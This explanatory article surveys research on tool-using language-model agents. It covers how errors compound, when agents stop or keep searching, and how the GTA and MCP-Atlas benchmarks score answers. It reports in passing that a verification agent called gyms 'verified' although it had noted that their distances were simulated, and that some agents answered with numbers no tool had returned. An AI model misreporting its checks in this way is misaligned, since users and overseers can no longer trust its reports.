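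A calculator can help a weaker model more than a stronger one. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained models to solve Countdown puzzles, which require combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. They distinguished calculation errors, where the model computes a step wrongly, from planning errors, where the final expression doesn't lead to the target. One response could contain both. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning errors were much more common with four.

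The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on 1,024 new puzzles.

| Training | Without calculator (%) | With calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 56.6 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, helped more than the calculator. A different reinforcement learning method reached 66.0% with the calculator, but Xu and Wang didn't test that method without it. The gain of 9.4 points in the first row may be partly due to better training data. To create the examples with calculator calls, Xu and Wang corrected wrong steps in the original examples. Where the model couldn't finish a corrected solution, they took the answer from a program that solves the puzzles exactly.

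In one puzzle, the numbers were 99, 11, 46 and 48, and the target was 44. The model without a calculator failed in all 16 attempts. In the published failure, it submitted (99 − 48) − 11 + 46, although it had already worked out that this equals 86. The model with a calculator succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts. In the published success, it found the solution (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) without the calculator, which it used only to confirm the answer.

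In a GTA task, too, the model has to find the right expression, and the calculator can only evaluate it. The expressions are simpler, though.

### How errors multiply in a product

The total in the graphics card task is the count times the price. If the count is too high by a fraction *a* and the price by a fraction *b*, the total is too high by a fraction *a* + *b* + *ab*. The *ab* term makes the error in the total larger than the sum of the two errors.

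| Count | Price | Total | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $599 | $1,797 | none |
| 4 | $599 | $2,396 | +33% |
| 3 | $799 | $2,397 | +33% |
| 4 | $799 | $3,196 | +78% |
| 2 | $799 | $1,598 | −11% |

The calculator returns each of these totals with the same precision. A miscount and a wrong price lead to almost the same total here, so a user who sees $2,397, as in Llama-3-70B's answer, can't tell which error occurred. Repeating the multiplication would give the same figure and wouldn't reveal the error.

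An answer is easier to check if it shows the numbers behind the total. GPT-4 wrote that the three men would need $1797, so a user could at least compare the count with the photo. GPT-4o answered only "$1797". The most useful answer would have been "3 men × $599 = $1,797", which lets the user check both inputs.

In the last row, the two errors partly cancel, so the total is closer to the correct total than it would be with only one of them. For example, a count of 2 at the right price gives $1,198. Errors rarely cancel exactly. With a count of 4, the price would have to be $449.25 to give the right total.

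Some calculations reduce the effect of earlier errors. In a division, two errors in the same direction partly cancel. If an agent used 90 mg instead of 75 for the vitamin C requirement and 64 mg instead of 53 for the content of an orange, it would get 141 grams, almost the right answer. Rounding up can remove an error, as in the egg task, where any count from 6 to 11 leads to two boxes.

### The chance that every step is right

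In the graphics card task, an agent has to make about six decisions: which tool to call first, what to count, what to search for, which price to take from the results, what to calculate and when to answer. If it makes each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735$$

or 73.5%. With different probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_t$ for the steps, the chance is their product. At 99% per step, six steps all succeed 94.1% of the time.

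Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 95% per step, the success rate drops below 50% after 14 steps. At 99%, this takes 69 steps. A small improvement per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. The formula assumes that each step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the first assumption.

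The share of runs without any error depends on how often errors occur together. Suppose a task has six steps, each right in 95% of runs. If the errors are independent, 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of runs are free of errors. This is close to the minimum of 70%, which occurs when the errors always fall in different runs and spoil 6 × 5% = 30% of them. If the errors always fall in the same runs, 95% are free of errors. Real errors often have a common cause. For instance, a model that misreads the question may choose both the wrong object label and the wrong expression. When errors occur together in this way, more runs are free of errors than the independent calculation predicts.

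Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that all of them are right, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability refers only to runs in which all earlier steps were right. GTA's step-by-step mode approximates this condition because it gives the model a correct history before each prediction. An average over complete runs also includes steps that follow a mistake, which may be harder.

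An agent can also make a mistake and still get the right answer. For example, GPT-4o searched for a price in the wrong year but reached the correct answer of $1,797. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the chance of a flawless run, which can be lower than the chance of a correct answer.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally reliable over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

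Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost always right, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that a language model continues the pattern in its context, so earlier wrong answers make another wrong answer more likely.

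Larger models were just as susceptible, and asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns helped. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also made much longer calculations possible. In tests, large models without written reasoning could look up and add no more than six numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about 99.99% per step, so a calculation with two or three numbers would almost never fail.

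*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the view that errors must accumulate over a long task. In its test, a model carries out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, through 196 interdependent tool calls. At 95% accuracy per step, the formula predicts a flawless run about once in 23,000 attempts. A 50% chance of a flawless run would require about 99.65% accuracy per step.

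A third way to model errors is to let the risk grow with each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \cdot \frac{d}{L}$$

where $\epsilon(d)$ is the chance of an error at step $d$, $\epsilon_0$ is the chance at the start, $\gamma$ sets how fast the risk grows, and $L$ is roughly the number of steps over which the model keeps good track of its own earlier work. The measurements also showed that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. But over the tested range of up to 60 steps, the growing risk had only a modest effect, so it probably matters little for a GTA task with two to eight steps.

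Self-conditioning could still matter in short tasks, because a single wrong number in the context may be enough to cause it. Claude 3's invented count of 6 reappeared in its final answer, although the model may simply have copied it. In more realistic tests, Sinha and colleagues estimated from descriptions of failed runs that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33% for an online shopping test and 48% for a test with simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from the descriptions whether earlier mistakes had caused later ones.

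### Whether agents notice and repair errors

A wrong price does no harm if the agent notices it before answering. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by altering the result of one tool call per run, using six models and 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel or trading shares. The tool returned either an error message or a plausible but wrong result, for example with a number shifted by 20% to 60%. A price of $799 instead of $599 is within this range, at 33% too high.

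| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem (%) |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3 |
| Plausible wrong result | 58.8 |
| Undisturbed result | 26.8 |

Agents reported problems in about a quarter of the undisturbed runs (last row), partly because the test environments produced real error messages. A wrong result (second row) therefore raised the reporting rate by only 32 percentage points. Another language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the cases they both assessed.

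Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result made no difference. Models with reasoning noticed problems 9.3 points less often than similar models without it, although they changed their plans more often. The lower rate is compatible with the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, because a model can check its own addition by redoing it but needs another source to check a price.

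After a wrong result, the agents reached the same final state about as often as in undisturbed runs. Kraishan compared the state of the simulated system at the end of each run. The wrong result had not changed that system, so an agent could overlook the wrong value and still count as recovered. In the graphics card task, however, the answer is calculated from the price, so overlooking a wrong price makes the total wrong.

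In the same study, two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Agents often have the evidence they need to correct a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where the timing of the error could be measured, it typically entered after about 18% of the steps. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent whose job was to check the work noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. *PIVOT* (2026) similarly reports that agents failed more often because they ignored information than because it was missing.

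Even when the agents responded to a problem, they usually tried again or changed their next action while keeping the false belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues found no response that fully removed the error, and only four that removed part of it. A language model did the classification, and the researchers haven't yet compared its judgements with human annotators' judgements.

These figures can't show how often agents repair their mistakes in general, because the sample contains only failures. It would leave out a run in which an agent found a wrong price, searched again and gave the right total. Including all runs would only partly solve the problem. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that a model that makes fewer mistakes may be left with the harder ones, so its repair rate can look worse than a weaker model's. Inserting the same wrong count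 or price into every model's run would allow a fairer comparison, if the test then checks the final total.

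## Deciding when to answer: stopping too early and continuing without progress

After each tool result, an agent can call another tool, answer, ask the user a question, or report that it can't answer. Some agents stop before they have the numbers they need, while others keep calling tools long after the calls stop helping.

### What an agent needs before it answers

In the graphics card task, an agent is ready to answer when it has a count of the men from the counting tool, a January price from the search tool, and a total calculated from these two numbers. The answer can still be wrong, because a tool can miscount or a page can be out of date, but the agent or the user can check the source of each number.

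Seven of the nine models in GTA's traces ended their runs without meeting this standard. An agent can stop too early in several ways:

| What the agent does | Example | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without calling any tool | DeepSeek-67B gives $599 per man from memory | count the men and search for the price |
| Answers with one number missing | an agent counts three men, then uses a price it remembers | search for the price |
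| Gives up after one poor result | GPT-3.5 gets a count of 0 and stops | try the label "men" |
| Asks the user for something a tool could supply | Qwen-72B asks for the price | search for the price |

The second example is hypothetical. It is probably the hardest for a user to spot, because the count is right and the answer looks complete.

### When to ask the user or decline

Asking the user makes sense if only the user knows the answer and that answer would change the result. In the graphics card task, for example, only the user knows which January they mean, and the price may depend on the year. If nobody can reply, as in GTA, the agent can state its assumption in the answer, as in "$1,797 at the January 2024 launch price".

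If the agent has tried the obvious variations and still lacks a number, it should decline to answer and pass on what it has found. "There are three men in the photo, but I couldn't find the January price" leaves the user with only one number to look up. GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large also replied that they couldn't give a total, but neither had searched for the price.

### Differences between model families in 2024

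Wang and colleagues counted the successful and failed tool calls of 16 models and found that model families differed in how readily they called tools. The "conservative" Qwen models made few calls, but a larger share of these succeeded than for most other open models. The "aggressive" Yi and DeepSeek models made many calls, often in an invalid form. The GPT models were in between and had the highest answer accuracy.

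The researchers therefore recommended that Qwen's developers make their models more likely to call tools, and that the developers of Yi and DeepSeek first train theirs to follow the format.

Qwen-72B had the highest answer accuracy of the open models (13.32%), ahead of DeepSeek-67B (9.51%) and Yi-34B (3.21%). Making a few valid calls apparently led to more correct answers than making many invalid ones. But in the graphics card task, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-34B made no calls, the opposite of their model families' usual behaviour. These findings are now mainly of historical interest.

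### Premature answers in MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, shows how often newer models stop too early. It gave 20 models 1,000 tasks written by experts. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The tasks use 220 tools from 36 real services, including search engines, databases, maps and a calculator. Each task offers 6 to 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the request doesn't name any. A model may make up to 100 tool calls.

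In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls. The user also asks for the start date and location of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate among those that started between 2015 and 2023. The agent has to search a collection of papers and a company database. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate, so an agent that stops at the first one gives an incomplete answer.

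Each task has a list of facts that the answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A language model grades how well the answer covers each fact, and the task counts as passed if the average grade is at least 0.75 out of 1.

For every failed task, a language model also diagnosed the cause. It received the reference solution, the agent's trace, the final answer and the missing facts. It then looked for where the run went wrong and chose the main cause from a list of 11. Its instructions were to treat the reference solution as one possible route, so that it wouldn't penalise an agent for taking another.

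Two of the causes are forms of answering too early. The most common cause overall was "early termination" (18.7% of about 6,900 failures), in which the agent understood the task but stopped before completing all the steps. Another 10.5% of failures were due to "no tool use", in which the agent answered from memory although the task required tools.

The last column of the table converts early termination into a share of all tasks, by multiplying it by the model's failure rate.

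| Model | Tasks passed (%) | No tool use (% of failures) | Early termination (% of failures) | Early termination (% of all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 44.5 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2 | 1.6 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6 | 3.0 | 41.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 4.4 | 36.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

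Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and o3 Pro stop early on almost the same share of all tasks. Early stopping makes up a far larger share of Gemini's failures because Gemini has fewer failures of other kinds.

o3 Pro's main problem was that it didn't start. In 40.1% of its failures it called no tool, which is about 22% of all its tasks. This was a strong reasoning model on mathematics and programming tests, and it also took longer per task than any other model in the comparison. Long reasoning evidently didn't lead it to look things up.

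GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, rarely stopped early. But they passed only 4.7 and 2.3 percentage points more tasks than their predecessors, because other errors became more common. "Faulty synthesis", in which an agent has the right results but combines them wrongly, rose from 11.2% to 19.8% of failures for OpenAI's models and from 8.7% to 25.0% for Anthropic's. Both newer models also had a larger share of failures without any tool call.

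Bandi and colleagues conclude that the newest agents persist for longer and then misuse what they find. Part of the change may instead come from how the failures were diagnosed. GLM-5.1, from a third company, has almost the same rate of early termination (3.8%), and on five of the 11 causes these three models lie outside the range of all 17 others. Three companies could have improved their models in the same way at about the same time. But a change in the diagnosing model or its instructions between batches could produce the same pattern, and the real fall in early termination would then be smaller.

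### Unproductive continuation when tools are unreliable

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Function Calling* that the opposite problem was more common. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, which might time out, rename a field, drop an input argument or contradict another tool. Every task could still be solved, for example by trying again or using another tool, but the best of the 12 models solved only 51.3%.

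The researchers sorted 8,130 failed runs by rules, mainly using the number of calls after the first error and the total number of calls relative to the number of tools in the task:

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation: many more calls without recovery | 48.6 |
| Early abandonment: stopping early or giving an invalid answer | 26.7 |
| Answer synthesis failure: using the tools but giving a wrong answer | 13.4 |
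| Under-utilization: using too few of the tools | 11.3 |

After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. Fewer than 12% of runs ended immediately.

Trying again is often sensible, but it helps only if the new attempt addresses the problem. On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave models that had failed either a short hint about what was wrong with the tools or ten more rounds without a hint. The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. Most of these agents could have solved the task if they had been told what was wrong. In normal use, though, nobody supplies a hint, and an agent may not detect that it has failed.

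### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both papers break down the failures of the same four models. The table shows shares of each model's failures.

| Model | Early termination in MCP-Atlas (%) | Early abandonment in ToolBench-X (%) | Ineffective continuation in ToolBench-X (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4 | 22.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.8 | 45.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
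| GLM-5.1 | 3.8 | 47.7 | 38.8 |

Of these four models, GPT-5.4 is the most likely to stop early in the first benchmark and the least likely in the second, so a model's tendency to stop early can vary between benchmarks.

The tasks explain part of the difference. MCP-Atlas tasks require several facts, so an agent can find some of them and miss the rest. ToolBench-X tasks require a single value, such as an amount or a date. Its tools are deliberately unreliable, which gives the agent a reason to call them again. Its prompt also tells the model to retry a failed tool or use another one, so the model may sometimes continue because it was instructed to.

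The definitions differ too. In MCP-Atlas, a language model judged whether the agent had stopped too soon. ToolBench-X used call counts, with the medians as thresholds (three calls after the first error, and one call per tool). At least half of the runs must be at or above a median, so the figure of 48.6% partly reflects the choice of threshold. Early abandonment also includes runs with an invalid answer, which an agent could give after many calls.

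An agent could fail the graphics card task in either way. The task needs two facts, so the agent can stop after finding only one. It can also keep repeating a search that returns nothing useful.

### Searching on without new evidence

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep searching because they don't notice that their results are useless. The agents answered questions that required two linked facts, using a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't influence the original run.

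The models recognised 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results as useless, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

These questions concerned lasting facts that a model may have learned from training. Forcing a model to answer would be riskier for the price of a graphics card, because a model relying on its training might answer $799 instead of $599. The harness should therefore also let the agent report that the price is missing.

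Agents that search longer aren't generally more accurate. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question and got 74.1% right. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, typically made 33 and got 38.0% right. Successful runs found their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards, while unsuccessful runs continued much longer without finding the rest of the evidence. Hard questions probably explain part of this, because they lead to both long searches and wrong answers.

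Searching too little can also cause failures. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined the failures of eight agents, which typically made between 5 and 75 calls in a failed run, depending on the agent. Among the agents that searched least, 29% to 33% of failures occurred because the agent never found the decisive evidence. The share was 16% to 19% among those that searched most, but they more often mishandled possible answers or ignored a condition in the question.

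### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on calls. GTA allows ten turns, which is plenty for a task that needs three calls. A limit keeps a run from going on too long, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether it has enough evidence. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming an agent that was stopped early would have given the same answer as in its full run.

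Telling the agent about the limit can make it delay its answer until it reaches that limit. When Zhang and colleagues stated a limit of eight actions, small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly waited until the last action to answer. With a limit of 16, they waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls when the tool was failing, without getting more answers right.

Stating a penalty for each call didn't help the small models either, and they still waited until the deadline to answer. The prompt valued a correct answer at 1 and deducted 0.05 per call, so another call was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. A first search for the card's price would easily do so, but a sixth version of the same query probably wouldn't.

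Enforcing a stopping rule in the harness worked better than describing it in a prompt, because the models followed the prompted rule only partly or not at all. After five useless results in a row, the harness allowed the agent only to answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six patterns of tool behaviour that included a working tool. A limit of five suits this test, in which tools that recovered did so after at most three failures, but other tools may need a different limit.

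Another approach is to set a confidence threshold, as in the image-and-search agent of Peng and colleagues. The agent stops when the model proposes to stop and rates its confidence above 0.7. It also stops after two failed calls in a row or after six steps. Before training, 32% of runs ended after a single step. Training raised the average from 2.27 to 4.28 steps, and 32% of runs then reached the limit of six. Accuracy rose as well, but training also changed which tools the model used, so the gain doesn't show that longer runs are better. It also doesn't show whether 0.7 is a good threshold. AutoTool's miscounts of computers and dogs suggest that confidence is a doubtful guide at any threshold.

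*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tests a required-evidence rule on two agents with opposite search habits. The rule lists the facts that a question requires, and a small model checks after each search whether the results support all of them. The smaller agent, with 3 billion parameters, used up its search limit on 78% to 88% of questions. The rule cut its searches by 20% to 45%, with little change in accuracy.

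The larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before it had all the evidence. When the researchers made it continue on 511 such questions from one dataset until the evidence was complete or it reached the limit, its accuracy on them rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. These results rely on lists of facts from the datasets' annotations. When a model wrote the lists from the questions alone, the smaller agent saved fewer searches.

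*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a stricter version that comes closest to the standard for the graphics card task. The agent must link each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program then checks that the result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right object and date. The program also repeats any calculation. If a check fails, the agent has to continue.

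In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, this rule allowed no unsupported answers, while an existing stopping program allowed 40. Across 132 runs, including 66 that began with complete evidence, the rule produced 97 properly supported answers and the existing program produced 92. The rule was therefore much better at blocking unsupported answers than at helping the agent find supported ones. It added an average of 0.9 turns and about a quarter of a cent per run. The tasks were artificial, and many of the faults were kinds that the rule was designed to catch.

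In the graphics card task, such a rule would have blocked Llama-3-70B's answer of $2,397, because no tool had returned a count or a price. Whether it would have worked with GPT-3.5 depends on the wording of the requirements. If they asked only for a count, a price and their product, GPT-3.5 could have searched for the price, multiplied it by its count of 0 and answered $0. To prevent this, the requirements would have to specify a count of men, so whoever writes them must already understand the question.

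## How answers are scored and what a score leaves out

In GTA, a program scores answer accuracy by comparing each final answer with a stored reference, without checking the agent's steps. An agent can therefore get credit for a correct answer it reached by luck, and may lose credit for a correct answer in an unexpected format.

### Matching the answer

Of GTA's 172 tasks with text answers, 156 are factual and 16 are open questions. Each factual task has a whitelist of phrases that the answer must contain and a blacklist of phrases it must not contain. For the egg task, Wang and colleagues print a whitelist of `[["2", "two"]]` and an empty blacklist.

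Under the stated rule, a correct answer includes all the terms on the whitelist, so it would need both "2" and "two". The double brackets suggest a more sensible rule, in which the phrases in an inner list are alternatives. With groups of alternatives $W_1, \ldots, W_m$ and a blacklist $B$, an answer would be correct if it contains at least one phrase from every $W_j$ and none from $B$. A question about the two teams in a basketball game would need two groups, one for each team.

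The result also depends on what "contains" means. A simple program looks for the phrase anywhere in the text, even inside a longer number (substring matching). A stricter one accepts only whole words and numbers. The table shows how each method would treat some possible answers, assuming the graphics card whitelist contains only "1797" and the program doesn't remove commas.

| Task | Answer | Actually correct? | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
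|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | "$1797" | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Graphics cards | "$1,797" | yes | rejects | rejects |
| Graphics cards | "$599 each" | no | rejects | rejects |
| Eggs | "2 boxes" | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Eggs | "12 eggs, so one box" | no | accepts | rejects |
| Eggs | "1 or 2 boxes" | no | accepts | accepts |

An agent that relied on the description tool's "dozen eggs" could easily give the answer in the fifth row. Substring matching would accept it because "12" contains "2". Whole-word matching avoids this error but could wrongly reject "142g" in the orange task because the unit follows the number without a space.

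Wang and colleagues don't specify which method GTA uses. *PAIR* (2026), a paper about training agents, mentions a "loose-matching mode" in GTA's scoring script but doesn't define it. The GTA paper gives 1797 as the answer to the graphics card task but doesn't print the task's whitelist, which may also include "1,797".

Commas probably have little effect on GTA scores, because they matter only for answers of 1,000 or more. Among the example answers in the paper, only the graphics card total and the 5,075 gallons of milk are that large. Substring matching would be a bigger problem, since many of the answers have only one or two digits.

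Factual answers get either full credit or none. DeepSeek-67B's correct price of $599 per man therefore scores the same as Yi-34B's unrelated text.

For an open question, three annotators each wrote a reference answer. The program turns the agent's answer and each reference into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

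The score is the highest of the answer's similarities to three references, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, a user shows a beach sign with the words "DANGEROUS CURRENT" and asks what to avoid. The reference solution ends with advice not to go into the water, which is correct but would probably score below 1 because its wording differs from all three references. An answer that recommends swimming despite the current could get a fairly high score because it would share many words with the references.

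GPT-4's published answer accuracy of 46.59% corresponds to 80.13 points out of 172, a fractional total that reflects partial credit. The 16 open questions can contribute between 0 and 16 points, so GPT-4 must have answered between 65 and 80 of the 156 factual questions correctly, or 42% to 51%.

Newer benchmarks score answers differently. MCP-Atlas has a language model grade each answer, which should solve the comma problem but can introduce grading errors. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate checking program for each of its 108 tasks. Each program checks what the agent changed in the software, such as the grades it entered for a course. For facts that change, such as NVIDIA's current shareholders, the program can look up the right answer during the test.

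### Right answers from flawed runs

GPT-4 and GPT-4o get the same credit for the graphics card task because both reached $1,797, although GPT-4o searched for the price in the wrong year. On another day, its query might have returned only the $799 card from January 2023. In the egg task, an agent that counts eight eggs instead of six also gets full credit, because both counts lead to two boxes.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how well they work. Their method, TRACE, has a language model assess the whole run. It stores every tool call and result in an "evidence bank" and measures three things:

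- *Efficiency* is the share of the collected evidence that the answer needed.
- *Hallucination* is the share of steps in which the agent's thought relies on something that no earlier tool result supports.
- *Adaptivity* is how often the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

GPT-4o's run would get full marks for efficiency, because the answer needed all three of its tool results. The model's assumption about the year would count as a hallucination if it appeared in a thought, but the published trace omits the thoughts.

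These measures have drawbacks too. If GPT-4o had counted the men again under another label to check the result, its efficiency would have fallen from 1 to 0.75. Correct facts from memory also count as hallucination, so a thought that gave the card's correct price, $599, before any search would count against the agent.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures into GTA's reference solutions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE correctly classified the efficiency of 94.6% of steps, compared with 86.1% when the same model judged the run without an evidence bank. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, TRACE's accuracy was 70.5%. Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

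### When a valid solution differs from the reference

GTA's step-by-step mode scores the steps, but only against a single reference chain. In the graphics card task, an agent can count the men first or look up the price first. If the reference chain starts with the count, a model that proposes a search is marked wrong on the first step, even though its plan is just as good.

The egg task has even more valid orders. The reference solution describes both pictures, reads the recipe and counts the eggs. If the only requirement is that the agent describes each picture before using another tool on it, these four calls can come in

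$$\frac{4!}{2 \times 2} = 6$$

different orders, and the reference contains one of them. An agent could also skip the second description, because the first already shows which picture contains the eggs.

Arguments raise a similar problem. "Men" and "man" are both suitable object labels, and a price search can be worded in many ways. If ArgAcc requires the same values as the reference, some low scores reflect differences in wording, not mistakes.

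For end-to-end runs, Wang and colleagues compare the set of tools an agent used with the reference set, regardless of order. They use the F1 score, which falls when an agent leaves out a reference tool or uses an extra one. Suppose an agent finds the number of eggs printed on the box and never calls the counting tool. The agent loses points for the missing tool even though its answer is right.

Listing every valid chain would solve the problem, but Kim and colleagues point out that it would be prohibitively expensive, so they designed TRACE to work without a reference chain. Checking only the outcome, as the Tool Decathlon does, also accepts any route to the solution, but it misses flawed steps that don't change the outcome.

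### Tasks on which the tools worked

The annotators discarded a question if a tool couldn't recognise its picture correctly. This was reasonable because Wang and colleagues wanted to test the language models, not the tools. As a result, the tools in the remaining tasks generally work when the agent calls them with the reference arguments, but they may still fail with other arguments.

GTA is easier than the same kind of task in everyday use because the annotators kept only questions on which the tools work. Suppose every question in a set needs both a counting tool that works on 80% of the pictures and a text-reading tool that works on 90%. If the tools' failures are independent, both work on 72% of the questions, and the annotators would keep only those. An agent that solves half of the remaining questions would solve 36% of the original set, unless it could recover from some of the tool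 failures. These numbers are hypothetical, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators discarded.

The selection also limits how well GTA can test whether agents check tool results, because an agent that accepts every count does well if the counts are nearly always right. Some tool errors remain, such as the "dozen eggs" in the description of a six-egg box, which the annotators could ignore because the counting tool gave the right number. But a benchmark with deliberately unreliable tools, such as ToolBench-X, tests this better.

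Some later tests may depend even more on the reference arguments. According to *PAIR*, GTA's own evaluation software first checks whether a call exactly matches one in the reference solution. If it does, the agent receives the recorded result. If not, calls that involve searching or reading text go to GPT-4o, and the rest go to the real tool.

This doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' description of end-to-end mode, in which the model actually calls the tools. The software may have changed since the original tests, or it may offer several settings. Recorded results make tests easier to repeat, but they help only agents that choose the same arguments as the annotators. Scores from the two setups may therefore not be comparable.

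### How precise a score is

GPT-4's score of 46.6% is an estimate from 172 tasks, and another set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. If each task is simply right or wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{172}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points. The plausible range for GPT-4's accuracy on tasks of this kind is therefore about 39% to 54%.

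GTA gives partial credit on its open questions, and partial-credit scores usually vary less than scores of 0 or 1. This has little effect on the margin, which would be about 7.1 points even if the 16 open questions contributed no uncertainty.

The second is that many tasks resemble each other, because the annotators wrote about ten new questions from each of 15 examples. An agent that can solve one question about the total price of some fruit can probably solve a similar one about drinks. If there are 12 text tasks in each family and the correlation between results within a family is 0.1, the margin grows by a factor of

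$$\sqrt{1 + (12 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 1.45$$

to almost 11 points. The real correlation is unknown, but 7.5 points is probably too low.

The margin of error also matters when comparing models. GPT-4 scored 5.1 points higher than GPT-4o. If the two models had worked on separate sets of 172 tasks, the margin of error for this difference would be about 10.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

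The two models worked on the same tasks, though, which makes the comparison more precise. How precise depends on the share of tasks that only one of them solved. If this share was below about 12%, a difference of 5.1 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If it was 30%, the margin of error would be about 8 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Checking this would require the results for each task, which the overall scores don't include.

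### Whether the tools made the difference

A correct answer after a tool call doesn't prove that the call was necessary. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photo. The agent wrote and ran a short program that only displayed the original photo again, then answered correctly. A model without tools also got the answer right on its first attempt.

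The researchers studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write and run code to edit images or calculate. They tested both on photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics, and compared three settings:

- the agent with its tools
- the same agent with a prompt that told it not to write code
- a separate model that had never seen a tool call in this training, although its training data came from the same collection as DeepEyesV2's.

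Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

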